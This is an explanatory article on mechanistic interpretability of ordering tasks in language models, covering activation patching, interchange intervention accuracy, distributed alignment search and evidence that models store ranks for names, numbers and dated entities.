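# Name-sorting and item-ordering tasks as tests of how language models represent comparisons

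## Sorting and name-comparison tasks, and why researchers use them

Name-sorting and item-ordering tasks are short questions about order that researchers ask language models to learn how the models work internally. A typical question is "Which name comes first in the alphabet, Clara or Brian?" A language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies the inner workings of such networks to find out what procedures they run. Ordering questions suit this field because they involve little besides a comparison between two things.

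Even a simple name-sorting task involves several steps. To say whether Brian or Clara comes first alphabetically, a model has to find the two names in the sentence and use their spelling, or at least their first letters, together with the order of the alphabet. It then has to compare the names, determine that B comes before C, choose Brian, and write "Brian" rather than "the second one". With Clara and Clare, the first four letters match, so the order depends on the fifth. A person would probably follow roughly these steps, but a network need not. It might store each name's place in the alphabet, the result of the comparison, or a marker on the chosen name, or it might produce "Brian" without storing any of these.

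### The family of tasks

In the simplest of these tasks, a model chooses between two items. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model, one worked example (the maximum of 12 and 4 is 12) and let it complete the same sentence for two new numbers. The model answers by repeating one of the items, so to answer correctly it must compare them and copy the right one.

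The answer to a yes/no question names neither item, so the model doesn't have to copy a name from the prompt. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, asked several models questions such as "Einstein born before Newton?", and Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, had a model judge statements like "a comes before b". But this format introduces a new problem, because a model can favour "yes" for reasons unrelated to order.

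With a longer list, the question can ask for the first, last, largest or smallest item. A good score is then harder to get by luck, because a guess is right one time in three for a list of three items and one time in five for a list of five. The question can also ask the model to write out the whole list in order. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), a study of how the frequency of a task in training text affects performance, used this form and found that GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with an accuracy of 0.80 and into reverse alphabetical order with an accuracy of 0.32. Newer models do better at plain sorting. *SortBench* (2025), a list-sorting benchmark, already found OpenAI's o3-mini close to solving it.

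In all of these tasks, the model can read the order from the letters or digits in the question. El-Shangiti and colleagues asked questions that require the model to recall two facts, such as two birth years, before comparing them. They took the birth years and death years of people and the latitudes of places from Wikidata, a free database of facts. They first asked the model for each fact on its own, dropped the entities it got wrong, and wrote 5,000 comparison questions about the rest. Llama 3 8B answered about 75% of the birth-year and death-year questions correctly with the best wording, but only 56% of the latitude questions, where guessing would get about half right.

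Some tasks have no fixed pair. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave GPT-2 small, an early and very small model, the text "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and looked at the next two digits, which should be above 32. *The Canonical Order Problem* (2026) asks a model to list the members of a set and checks how closely the list follows the customary order. Singh's *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) and *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) both used invented orders. They trained small networks only on neighbouring pairs (A before B, B before C), then tested them on pairs further apart. Psychologists call this transitive inference and have long tested animals on it.

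### Why researchers use them

In these tasks, the experimenter always knows the right answer, so nobody has to judge the quality of a response. A few lines of code can generate thousands of questions and their answers. Hindupur and colleagues, for example, drew 1,000 random pairs of two-digit numbers and included each pair again in the opposite order.

Single swaps matter more for studying the model's inner workings. The answer to "Clara or Brian?" is Brian, and it stays the same if Diana replaces Clara but changes if Anna does. Experimenters can therefore change an item with or without changing the answer, then look for whatever inside the model changes with one but not the other. Few natural questions let them separate the two this cleanly.

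A model may favour the item it read first, or favour some names over others, and the mirrored pairs guard against both. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library used to inspect the internals of language models, gives an example from GPT-2 small. The last stage of that model raises the logit of "John" by about one unit relative to "Mary", whatever the sentence. Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes the probability of each possible next word, and a lead of one logit makes one word nearly three times as probable as another. This advantage cancels if every pair of names appears in both roles.

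Researchers also restrict which items they use. The tutorial uses only names that the model processes as a single unit, and keeps all its prompts the same length so that each position has the same role in every prompt. Hindupur and colleagues kept only pairs with different leading digits, because their model writes numbers digit by digit and the effect of an experiment has to show in the first digit. These choices make the results cleaner but exclude the hard cases, such as Clara and Clare, or 41 and 47.

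Researchers can also vary the form of a comparison by asking for the last name instead of the first, turning the choice into a yes/no question, or changing the ordering rule. One word-sorting task in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult reasoning problems, supplies a new alphabet, such as the English one with two letters swapped. *SortBench* proposes sorting clothing sizes and categories whose order the prompt defines. If a model had one general way of comparing, its inner workings should look similar across these variants. Wording alone can change behaviour a lot, though. When El-Shangiti and colleagues tried ten phrasings of the birth-year comparison on Llama 3 8B, accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 75.6%.

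### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar layers. Before the first layer, the model cuts the text into tokens. A token is often a whole short name or a piece of a longer one. The model receives each token as an entry in a fixed vocabulary, without its letters, so it has to learn the spelling of a one-token name from training.

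Each token position then has a running vector, the residual stream. It begins as a code for the token and its place in the text, and every layer adds to it:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

GPT-2 small has 12 layers and a vector of 768 numbers, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers and a vector of 3,584 numbers. Because the vector is a sum of contributions from the model's parts, researchers can ask how much any one part contributed to the final scores.

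An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. It gives each earlier position a weight, reads from the vectors there in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the current position's vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) updates each position using only the vector at that position. Each MLP neuron responds to some pattern in the vector and, when active, adds its own contribution. So information about Clara can reach Brian's position only through an attention head. Once information about both is in the same vector, a neuron can work on it together.

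Attention heads in these models can't read from later positions in the text. In any ordering task where Clara comes before Brian, the vector at "Clara" therefore contains nothing about Brian at any layer, and the model can't compare the two before it reaches "Brian". Hindupur and colleagues found that the model compares two numbers at the position of the second. A head in layer 14 copies the first number to that position, where MLP neurons compute which is larger. With three numbers, the model computes at the second whether it is larger than the first, computes at the third whether it is larger than both, and combines the results at the last token.

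"No earlier" is only a lower limit, because a model could carry both names forward and compare them at the end of the prompt. It might have to if the question follows the names, since at Brian's position it would not yet have read what to do with them. The limit also depends on whether the model can look ahead. Qi and Zhong, who trained tiny transformers to sort small integers at a bootcamp in January 2023, built some that could look in both directions. These did significantly better than the backward-looking ones. The result surprised Qi and Zhong because, in their setup, a backward-looking network could in principle express everything a bidirectional one could.

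Nearly all the experiments use two tools. The first is the probe, a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a variable from a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. El-Shangiti and colleagues trained a regression to predict a person's birth year from the vector at the last token of the name. It accounted for more than 80% of the variation in the years, so the vector contains the year in an easily readable form. This does not show that the model uses the year, because a probe can pick up features that the model does not use, as Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) warn in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*.

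Activation patching changes part of a model's computation to test whether the answer depends on it. Researchers run the model on "Anna or Brian?" and save its activations. They then run it on "Clara or Brian?", replacing only the activation at one chosen layer and position with the saved one. If the answer shifts, it depended on something represented there. Researchers usually repeat this for every layer and position and map the results, scoring each patch on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the patched run behaves just like the "Anna or Brian?" run. The map shows which locations matter but, according to the TransformerLens tutorial, not how they connect.

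### Choosing a name without comparing

The best-known experiment with names in this field involves no ordering. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied a task called indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". It gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. A model can solve the task by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and writing the one that remains.

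Wang and colleagues traced this procedure to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups. At the second "John", one group attends to the first "John" and detects the repetition. Another group moves that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes a third group, the name movers, attend less to John. The name movers then attend to Mary and copy her name into the output. Patching supports this account. In the TransformerLens tutorial, the information that decides the answer is at the repeated name in the early layers and moves to the final token around layers 7 and 8. When the researchers disabled the name movers, other heads copied the name instead. A component can therefore look unimportant in such a test merely because others compensate for its loss.

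The procedure works the same way with any two other names in the sentence, because it doesn't use alphabetical order. It rules out John because that name has already appeared, which is a fact about John alone. Whether Brian comes first alphabetically, however, depends on the other name, since Brian comes before Clara but after Anna.

The two tasks seem to rely on different parts of the model. In the tutorial's analysis of indirect object identification, only the attention layers add noticeably to the correct name's lead, which the tutorial attributes to the task mostly involving moving information around. Wang and colleagues could disable any single MLP after the first layer without much harm to performance, but the model could no longer do the task when they disabled all of them together. In the number comparisons of Hindupur and colleagues, the neurons do the comparing. These are different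 models from different years, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

Indirect object identification and the greater-than task of Hanna and colleagues are also scored differently. Tigges and colleagues followed both tasks through the training of Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many stages of training. For indirect object identification, they could subtract one name's logit from the other's. In the greater-than task, there are 67 acceptable endings after "1732 to the year 17", so they added up the probabilities of 33 through 99 and subtracted the total probability of 00 through 32.

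Picking the list item that meets a condition falls between the two kinds of task. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* that models often encode the condition in a few attention heads and apply it after reading the list, but can also test each item as they read it and store the result there as a flag. Both methods work when each item passes or fails the condition by itself. Early flags are less suited to "first in the alphabet", because if Clara comes before Brian in the list, the model cannot rule out Clara until it reads Brian.

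### Names, numbers and letters in the published work

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published study that traces alphabetical name sorting inside a pretrained model, meaning a model trained on general text and not on the sorting task. One may exist, since the literature is large and grows quickly. For now, the question about Clara and Brian seems to be an illustration rather than an experiment with published results.

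Lu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct judge statements about the order of single letters and compare common words. They had previously found a direction in the model's activations that tracked whether it supported or opposed statements of opinion, such as those on abortion. The direction that separated true from false statements about letters was almost the same, with a correlation of 0.995. When they pushed the activations along it, the model changed both its answers about word order and the reasons it gave. For example, it defended the false claim that "ice" precedes "house" by writing that i comes before h. The same direction also tracked whether sums like "1+2=4" were right. Because opinions and sums share this direction, it looks like a general signal for agreeing or disagreeing and is unlikely to be where the model represents the order of two words.

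Other studies involve letters or alphabetical order but don't examine how models compare words. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) included the task of choosing the alphabetically first word in a list, but GPT-J and Llama 2 13B, two open models of the time, did no better than chance, and the study took the task no further. By 2025, larger open models could do it. *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings* (2025) inserts a stored summary of a task into selected attention heads and measures how well the model then performs. When choosing the alphabetically first of three words, one of its larger models scored 96.7 with heads selected on that task, 94.8 with heads selected on the five-word version, and 41.0, not far above guessing, with heads selected for picking an animal out of a list of objects. The heads that matter are therefore fairly specific to alphabetical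 choice, but this shows only where the model registers which task to do, not how it ranks words. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) studies first letters but involves no comparison, and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on counting letters in words, found letter information scattered over many heads.

Numbers have received far more attention. Besides the work on Qwen and GPT-2, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, followed a one-layer network as it learned to sort lists of numbers, much as Qi and Zhong had done on a smaller scale. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports that small transformers trained to sort settle on one of two methods, depending on the random seed. El-Shangiti and colleagues' study of dated entities includes people's names but orders them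 by year. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) studies several kinds of small network trained to sort letters, turning strings like QMZVR into MQRVZ. These networks could be described reasonably well without recording the order in which the letters arrived, unlike networks trained to copy or reverse a string.

The gap is probably due in part to practical problems. The first models whose internals researchers learned to analyze were small, and if GPT-J could not find the alphabetically first of three words, there was no skill to explain. Names also vary in length and in how they split into tokens, which makes token positions harder to match.

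Findings about how models compare numbers may not apply to names. The size of a two-digit number matters in much ordinary text, so it is useful for a model to represent that size whenever it reads the number. The alphabetical position of "Clara" matters in an index or a class register and almost nowhere else. A model might also represent that position whenever it reads the name, or it might work it out from the letters only when a task requires it.

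## The intermediate variables, and experiments that tell them apart

To find out how a model chooses Brian over Clara, researchers list the intermediate values each possible procedure would have to store, then use activation patching to test whether the model stores them.

### Four candidates and a causal model

Four intermediate variables matter most in ordering tasks. The last column of the table gives their values for the question "Which name comes first in the alphabet: Clara, Brian?"

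| Variable | What it encodes | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | One item's place on the ordered scale | C for Clara, B for Brian |
| Comparison variable | How the two items are ordered, separately from the items | "The first-listed name is earlier" is false |
| Winning position | Which listed item is the answer, without its name or rank | Second |
| Output name | The name to write | Brian |

Each variable depends on others, and a causal model shows how. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use causal models in which every variable has a set of possible values and a rule that computes its value from the variables feeding into it. For two names, the model looks like this:

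```
name 1 → rank 1 ─┐
                 ├→ comparison → winning position → output name
name 2 → rank 2 ─┘                      ↑                ↑
                                     question      name 1, name 2
```

The comparison is true if the first-listed name has the earlier rank. If the question asks which name comes first alphabetically, the winning position is 1 when the comparison is true and 2 when it is false. If the question asks which name comes last, the positions are reversed. The output name is the name at the winning position.

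This diagram is a hypothesis. It is a good description if it still agrees with the network when corresponding changes are made to both. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, express this requirement as an equation between two routes. One route changes the network and then translates its output into the terms of the simple model. The other translates the input first and then makes the corresponding change in the simple model. If the simple model is a correct abstraction, both routes give the same result.

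### Swapping names

The swaps below are hypothetical examples. The base prompt, which receives the patch, asks whether Clara or Brian comes first in the alphabet, and the model normally answers Brian. The source prompt, which supplies the patch, asks the same question about two other names. The experimenter patches one site, meaning all or part of the vector at one layer and token position.

The first source lists Dora, Felix, and the second lists Adam, Felix. The answer to the base prompt after each patch depends on what the site holds:

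| What the site holds | Patch from Dora, Felix | Patch from Adam, Felix |
|---|---|---|
| Output name | Dora | Adam |
| Winning position | Clara | Clara |
| Rank of the first item | Brian | Clara |
| Nothing relevant | Brian | Brian |

If the site holds the output name, the model writes the source's answer, even though that name isn't in the base prompt. If it holds the winning position, the model writes "Clara" with either source, because both supply the value "first" and Clara is first in the base's list. If it holds the first item's rank, the model treats Clara as if her name began with D with the first source and with A with the second. It then writes "Brian" in the first case, because D comes after B, and "Clara" in the second, because A comes before B and the patch changed only her rank.

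Both sources are necessary. With only "Dora, Felix", a site that holds the first item's rank can't be distinguished from an irrelevant site, because both give Brian. With only "Adam, Felix", a site that holds the first item's rank can't be distinguished from one that holds the winning position, because both give Clara.

The two sources together still leave some possibilities open. For example, the site might hold the rank of the second item. Felix is second in both sources, so the model would compare Clara with a name in F and answer Clara both times, as it would if the site held the winning position. A third source, Adam, Anna, distinguishes these hypotheses. The first name wins again, so the model should answer Clara if the site holds the winning position. If the site holds the second item's rank, Anna's rank would replace Brian's and beat Clara's, so the model should answer Brian.

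A patch can also replace a whole name. For example, patching the vector at "Clara" before the first layer has the same effect as editing the prompt, so the answer would be Brian for the Dora source and Adam for the Adam source. To get Clara from the Adam source, the patch has to change Clara's rank without changing her name, which is possible only if the model stores the two separately.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) describes the same kind of swap for a multiple-choice question. The base prompt is a question about the colour of coconuts, with four options labelled X, C, P and A. Brown is the second option, so the correct answer is C. In the source prompt, the labels are K, B, Q and D, and the correct option is fourth. The patched model should answer A, the fourth label in the base prompt, if the patch carries the position of the correct option, and D if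 it carries the answer letter itself.

### Separating the comparison from the winning position

In all of these name swaps, the question is which name comes first in the alphabet. The comparison is then true exactly when the winning position is 1, so no choice of names can separate the two variables unless the question also changes.

Suppose the base prompt is a question about which name comes last, Clara or Brian. The model normally answers Clara. The two source prompts are still questions about which name comes first, with the names listed as Dora, Felix in one and Felix, Dora in the other.

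| What the site holds | Patch from Dora, Felix | Patch from Felix, Dora |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison variable | Brian | Clara |
| Winning position | Clara | Brian |

In Dora, Felix, the first-listed name is earlier. If the patch carries that comparison into the base, the model treats Clara as earlier than Brian. The base task is to give the later name, so the model answers Brian. If the patch instead carries the winning position, which is "first", the model answers Clara. With Felix, Dora, both values are reversed, so the model answers Clara if the patch carries the comparison and Brian if it carries the winning position.

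This test can still mislead if the patch transfers more than the comparison. Suppose a vector holds both the comparison and the fact that the question asks for the first name. Patching the whole vector would transfer both, and the model would then compute the source's winning position. The answers would be Clara, then Brian, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the site holds a winning position. To avoid this, researchers need a way to patch only the part of the vector that holds the comparison.

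If the question comes after the names, the model has not yet read "first" or "last" when it processes the second name, so a site there could hold a comparison but not a winning position.

### Scoring the patches

Researchers make the same kind of swap on many pairs of prompts and count how often the network and the causal model agree. This gives the interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = patched runs with the predicted answer / all patched runs

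If 170 out of 200 patched runs give the answer that the causal model predicts, the IIA is 0.85. An IIA of 1 for every variable would mean that every possible swap has the same effect in the algorithm and the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper on whether a network's behaviour singles out one explanation, calls this approach "what-then-where" because researchers first propose an algorithm and then search for its variables in the network.

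A score below 1 is harder to interpret because an irrelevant site can score well above zero. In the first set of name swaps, the rank hypothesis predicts Brian, then Clara. An irrelevant site gives Brian both times and a site that holds the winning position gives Clara both times, so each scores 0.5. Under the winning-position hypothesis, which predicts Clara both times, the irrelevant site scores 0. An IIA should therefore be compared with a baseline for the same hypothesis and prompts.

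If a model often gets the unpatched questions wrong, the patched runs will contain errors unrelated to the hypothesis. One solution is to drop any pair in which the model answers the base or the source incorrectly, but the result then describes only how the model reaches correct answers.

IIA looks only at the final answer, so it misses a patch that weakens an answer without overturning it. The recovered logit difference measures these partial effects. Researchers using it usually call the source prompt "clean" and the base prompt "corrupted", even if there is nothing wrong with the base. They take the difference between the logits of two possible answers in each run and calculate:

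recovered logit difference = (patched - corrupted) / (clean - corrupted)

For example, suppose the clean prompt asks which of Clara and Brian comes last, and the corrupted prompt asks which comes first. Clara's logit minus Brian's is 3 in the clean run, -2 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching. The recovered difference is (1 - (-2)) / (3 - (-2)) = 0.6, and the model now answers Clara. If the patched difference were -0.5, the recovered difference would be 1.5/5 = 0.3, but the model would still answer Brian, so IIA would show no effect. The recovered difference can fall below 0 if the patch strengthens the corrupted run's answer, or rise above 1 if the patch pushes the logit difference past its clean value.

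The result depends on which two answers the researchers compare. A patch that made the model answer "Dora" might hardly affect the logit difference between Clara and Brian, so Hindupur and colleagues adapted the formula. When they patch from a prompt with 60 and 10 into a prompt with 3 and 10, a successful patch moves the winning position and makes the model answer 3, so they compare the logits of 3 and 10. They call the result position recovery. The clean prompt contains no 3, and they treat the denominator as only a rough scale.

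### How distributed alignment search learns a direction

The simplest way to patch part of a vector is to copy some of its entries and leave the others. Geiger and colleagues show why this can fail, using a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two neurons and answers "true" if their values sum to more than 1.8.

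The neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes both inputs. Their values are -0.34 and 0.94 for the inputs 0 and 1, and 0.60 and 1.28 for the inputs 1 and 1. An experimenter who wants to change the first input from 0 to 1 might copy the first neuron's value from the second run into the first. The sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network still answers "false". It looks as if the network does not represent the first input separately.

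But if the experimenter first undoes the rotation, the two values become the inputs, 0 and 1. Changing the 0 to 1 and rotating again gives 0.60 and 1.28. These add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true". The first input was stored along a direction of its own across both neurons.

In a language model nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it from examples. To look for a single direction that holds the winning position, the steps are:

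1. Researchers write down the causal model and choose a variable, here the winning position.
2. They collect pairs of base and source prompts. For each pair, they use the causal model to work out what the base's answer should be after the swap.
3. They choose a layer and token position, and start with a random direction of length one in the vector space there.
4. They run both prompts and measure how far each vector extends along the direction. If the base measures -2 and the source measures 3, they add 5 units of the direction to the base's vector. Everything at right angles to the direction stays as it was.
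5. The model completes its computation from the changed vector. A loss function measures how little probability the model gives to the expected answer.
6. Gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks, turns the direction slightly so that the loss falls. The language model's own weights don't change.
7. After many repetitions, the researchers measure IIA on new pairs of prompts.

The swap in the fourth step has a short formula, where the coordinate is how far a vector extends along the direction:

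new vector = base vector + (source coordinate - base coordinate) × direction

DAS can also learn several directions at once by rotating the whole vector. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates. Each variable in the causal model has its own group of coordinates, and another group contains activity that doesn't affect the behaviour.

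The training pairs determine which variables DAS can tell apart. If every prompt asks for the first name in the alphabet, the comparison and the winning position predict the same answers, so DAS can find a direction that fits either one. Adding pairs that mix "first" and "last" makes the predictions differ, so DAS can distinguish the two variables. Even then, a high IIA shows only that the direction can control the answer, not that the model normally relies on it.

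### Comparison variables in Alpaca

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied Boundless DAS to a task that consists of two number comparisons. Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters, had to say yes only if an item's price was between two given amounts. Boundless DAS extends DAS by learning the number of directions used to represent a variable as well as where they point.

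Wu and colleagues wrote four causal models, all of which would answer every question correctly:

- The first stores whether the price is above the lower limit.
- The second stores that result and also whether the price is below the upper limit.
- The third stores the midpoint of the range and checks the price's distance from it.
- The fourth stores the two limits together as a range.

The candidate variables predict different results when researchers patch a variable from a source prompt into a base prompt. Suppose the task is to say whether a price is between 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and the base price is 3.50, so the answer is yes. Source prompts with prices of 9.50 and 1.00 both have the answer no. If the patch carries only whether the price is above the lower limit, the 9.50 source should leave the base's answer at yes, and the 1.00 source should change it to no. If the patch carries the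 final answer, both sources should change it to no.

Alpaca answered 85% of the unpatched questions correctly. IIA reached at least 0.85 for the two causal models that check the price against the limits, compared with about 0.50 when a random rotation replaced the learned one. IIA peaked at around 0.72 for the midpoint and the stored range, with a random baseline of about 0.60. The results favour separate comparison variables, at least for prices in this one model. Wu and colleagues report the best of three training attempts for each setting because gradient descent can get stuck before it finds the best alignment.

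### When a comparison is only two items side by side

A site could hold the ranks of both names without holding the result of comparing them. Patching it would copy in both of the source's ranks, and the model would then compare them and get the source's result. In every swap of this kind, the site would behave as if it held a comparison variable.

Geiger and colleagues found a case like this when they fine-tuned a pretrained language model to judge whether one sentence makes another true. The sentences in each pair differed in only one word. "Dog" entails "mammal", for instance, because every dog is a mammal. Using DAS, they found a part of the model's activations that matched a true-or-false variable for whether the first word entails the second, with an IIA of 100%. On closer analysis, that part divided into a representation of each word, so the model had stored the two words rather than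 the relation between them.

A small network that they trained from scratch on a different task gave the opposite result. Given two pairs of items, the network had to say whether the pairs matched, meaning that the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS again reached an IIA of 100%, this time for two variables that each record whether one pair is equal. These representations did not divide into representations of the items, so the network had stored the relation itself.

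The same check would work for names. If a site holds two ranks, a smaller patch inside it should carry the first rank alone and produce the answers Brian, then Clara, in the first set of swaps. If the site holds only the comparison, no smaller patch should produce those answers.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Scores for locating variables are hard to compare when researchers use different models and prompts. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which gives competing methods the same tests. One half tests methods for finding the components that matter for a task. The other half tests methods for locating causal variables, and supplies the causal models, base prompts and source prompts. Entrants submit a way of re-expressing the model's vectors and state which of the resulting features hold the variable. For most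 tasks the score is IIA.

Mueller and colleagues tested several methods themselves. The crudest method patches the whole vector, and another learns which entries of the vector to patch. A third learns which features of a sparse autoencoder to patch. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a vector as a large set of features, with only a few active at a time. DAS is the only method of the group that uses the causal model to construct the directions it patches. For each layer, they kept the result from the best token position, and they reported both the average over layers and the result for the best layer.

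None of the tasks requires ordering items, but the multiple-choice task is similar to one that does. A typical question states that a box is brown, asks for its colour, and lists four labelled colours. The causal model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its label. This position and label correspond to the winning position and the output name. Some source prompts change both the position and the labels, so the two variables predict different answers, as in the coconut example. The scores below are IIA percentages, giving the average over layers first and the best layer's score in brackets.

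| Model | Position, whole vector | Position, DAS | Label, whole vector | Label, DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 44 (77) | 77 (93) | 61 (100) | 95 (97) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46 (68) | 77 (91) | 77 (100) | 94 (100) |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 49 (99) | 78 (100) | 35 (99) | 86 (95) |

The label is easy to find, since in every model some layer has a vector that almost always transfers the source's label when patched whole. The position is harder to isolate in Gemma and Llama, where patching the whole vector works at best 77% and 68% of the time. DAS raises these figures to 93% and 91%, so other information in the same vector caused many of the whole-vector patch's failures. Sparse autoencoder features did worse than the plain entries of the vector. Their best score for position was 65% in both models, while the plain entries reached 84% in Gemma and 73% in Llama.

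Mueller and colleagues take the multiple-choice results as strong evidence that the models compute a position before retrieving the label. The evidence comes from a small set of questions, with about 100 for training, but it holds up fairly well on a larger set of school science questions, where the best-layer DAS scores for position are 88% in Gemma and 84% in Llama. In both tasks, though, whether an option is right doesn't depend on the other options, so the model doesn't have to rank them. The results therefore concern how a model keeps track of a chosen item, not how it compares items.

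The only benchmark task with people's names is indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues looked for two variables, the repeated name's position and the name itself, in the four attention heads that reduce that name's score. They measured the squared error between the logit difference predicted by the causal model and the network's actual logit difference, so lower is better. Patching whole heads gave errors of 2.45 for position and 2.82 for the name. DAS reduced them to 2.20 and 2.08. When they had to assign whole heads to variables, three heads fitted position best and one fitted the name. GPT-2 therefore seems to represent a name's position separately from its identity.

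The closest thing to a comparison variable is in two-digit addition, where the causal model has a yes/no variable for whether the last digits produce a carry, as in 17 + 25. Like a comparison, it depends on both numbers. In Gemma, DAS reached an IIA of only 35% in its best layer, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance level. In Llama it reached 65%. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that a search for straight directions cannot find, but a low IIA can't distinguish between these possibilities.

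A public competition on the benchmark later that year included more flexible searches. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team added non-linear functions to DAS. The average score for the position of the right option rose from 77% to 81% in Llama and from 78% to 81% in Qwen. On the carry in Llama, a simplified version averaged 53%, against 54% for ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues also warn that a search with this much freedom can find variables that the model doesn't contain.

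All these methods require researchers to write the algorithm before studying the model. Muratore and Mathis point out that IIA uses only the answer the algorithm predicts after a swap, not its inner steps. Their method needs only a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change the choice among them. It takes the expected answers from the unpatched model, including its wrong ones. On the benchmark, it performs about as well as DAS with the same amount of data. To look for the winning position in a name-sorting task, researchers would list the two names in prompt order and require each swap to select the name at the position chosen in the source prompt.

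## The view that models rank each item and compute a comparison

On this view, a model answers "Clara or Brian?" by representing each name's alphabetical rank, bringing the two ranks together at one token position, computing which comes earlier, and using the result to choose a name. This would require less storage than keeping a separate answer for each pair. The 90 two-digit numbers form 8,010 ordered pairs, but a model can compare them all using just 90 stored ranks.

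On this view, models hold and use a rank for each item, and they compute a comparison variable from those ranks. Evidence for the ranks comes from several models and kinds of item, but the best evidence for the comparison variable comes from one model tested on two-digit numbers.

### Ranks for people and places

The name "Karl Popper" doesn't contain a birth year, so a model that represents the year when it reads the name must have learned it in training. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, looked for such representations in Llama 2 13B. They asked the model about six properties, including birth year, population and latitude, using 1,000 well-known people or places for each. They took the vector at the last token of each name and applied partial least squares (PLS), a regression that looks for a few directions along which the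 vectors vary with the quantity of interest. For birth years, seven directions out of a possible 5,120 accounted for 91% of the variation in the model's answers. The result was weakest for elevation, at 43%. When they shuffled the answers, the method found nothing useful.

They then edited the vectors. The unedited model gives Popper's birth year as 1902. Pushing his vector one way along the fifth direction changed the answer to 1929, then 1957, and eventually 2012, while pushing it the other way changed the answer to 1880. Results along other directions were less consistent. Increasingly strong backward pushes along the first direction gave 1619, then 1888, then 1815. Still, the model clearly relies on something along these directions when it gives a year.

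Stating a year is different from comparing two. El-Shangiti and colleagues therefore took their vectors from comparison questions. The regression that predicted birth years well from these vectors used five PLS directions. It also worked for death years and latitudes in Llama 3 8B, and for birth years, the only property they tried, in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. To test whether the models use this information, they left the first entity alone and edited the vector at the last token of the second:

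new vector = old vector + α × first PLS direction, scaled to length one

α sets the size of the edit. The correct answer to "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" is yes, because Cristiano Ronaldo was born in 1985 and Lionel Messi in 1987. If the edit moves Messi's birth year to before 1985, the model should switch its answer to no.

For birth and death years, these edits changed the answer clearly more often than edits in a random direction. For latitudes the gap was small, but Llama 3 8B's accuracy on those questions was already close to chance. The edits stopped working about halfway through each model. In Mistral they worked best around layer 11 and had no effect by about layer 16 of 32, and in Qwen the effect ended abruptly around layer 16 of 28. This is consistent with the view if the model has already read the second person's year by then and passed it on, so that changing the name's vector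 no longer affects the answer.

However, El-Shangiti and colleagues counted every changed answer, whichever way it changed, so they did not check that a later year for Messi makes "yes" more likely and an earlier year makes it less likely. A push that made the model more inclined to answer "no" would also have counted as a success. The random pushes show that the effect isn't just general disruption, but they can't rule out such a shift toward "no". Qwen also performed weakly on the birth-year comparisons to begin with, giving exactly the expected answer to only 58.1% of them with the best of ten phrasings.

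### Ranks learned from neighbouring pairs

A model given only comparisons between neighbouring items can compare distant pairs in two ways. It can chain the facts together (A before B, B before C, so A before C), which should make distant pairs harder, or it can place the items along a line and compare their positions, which should make distant pairs easier. People, monkeys and rodents find distant pairs easier, a pattern psychologists call the symbolic distance effect.

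Singh found the same pattern in one-layer transformers with about 50,000 parameters, which learned invented orders of 10, 15 or 20 items from neighbouring pairs. Even when a network judged the distant pairs correctly, the right answer's lead in logits grew with the number of places between the two items. The items' input embeddings had also lined up in order. With 15 items, an item's position along the embeddings' main direction correlated with its rank at 0.96.

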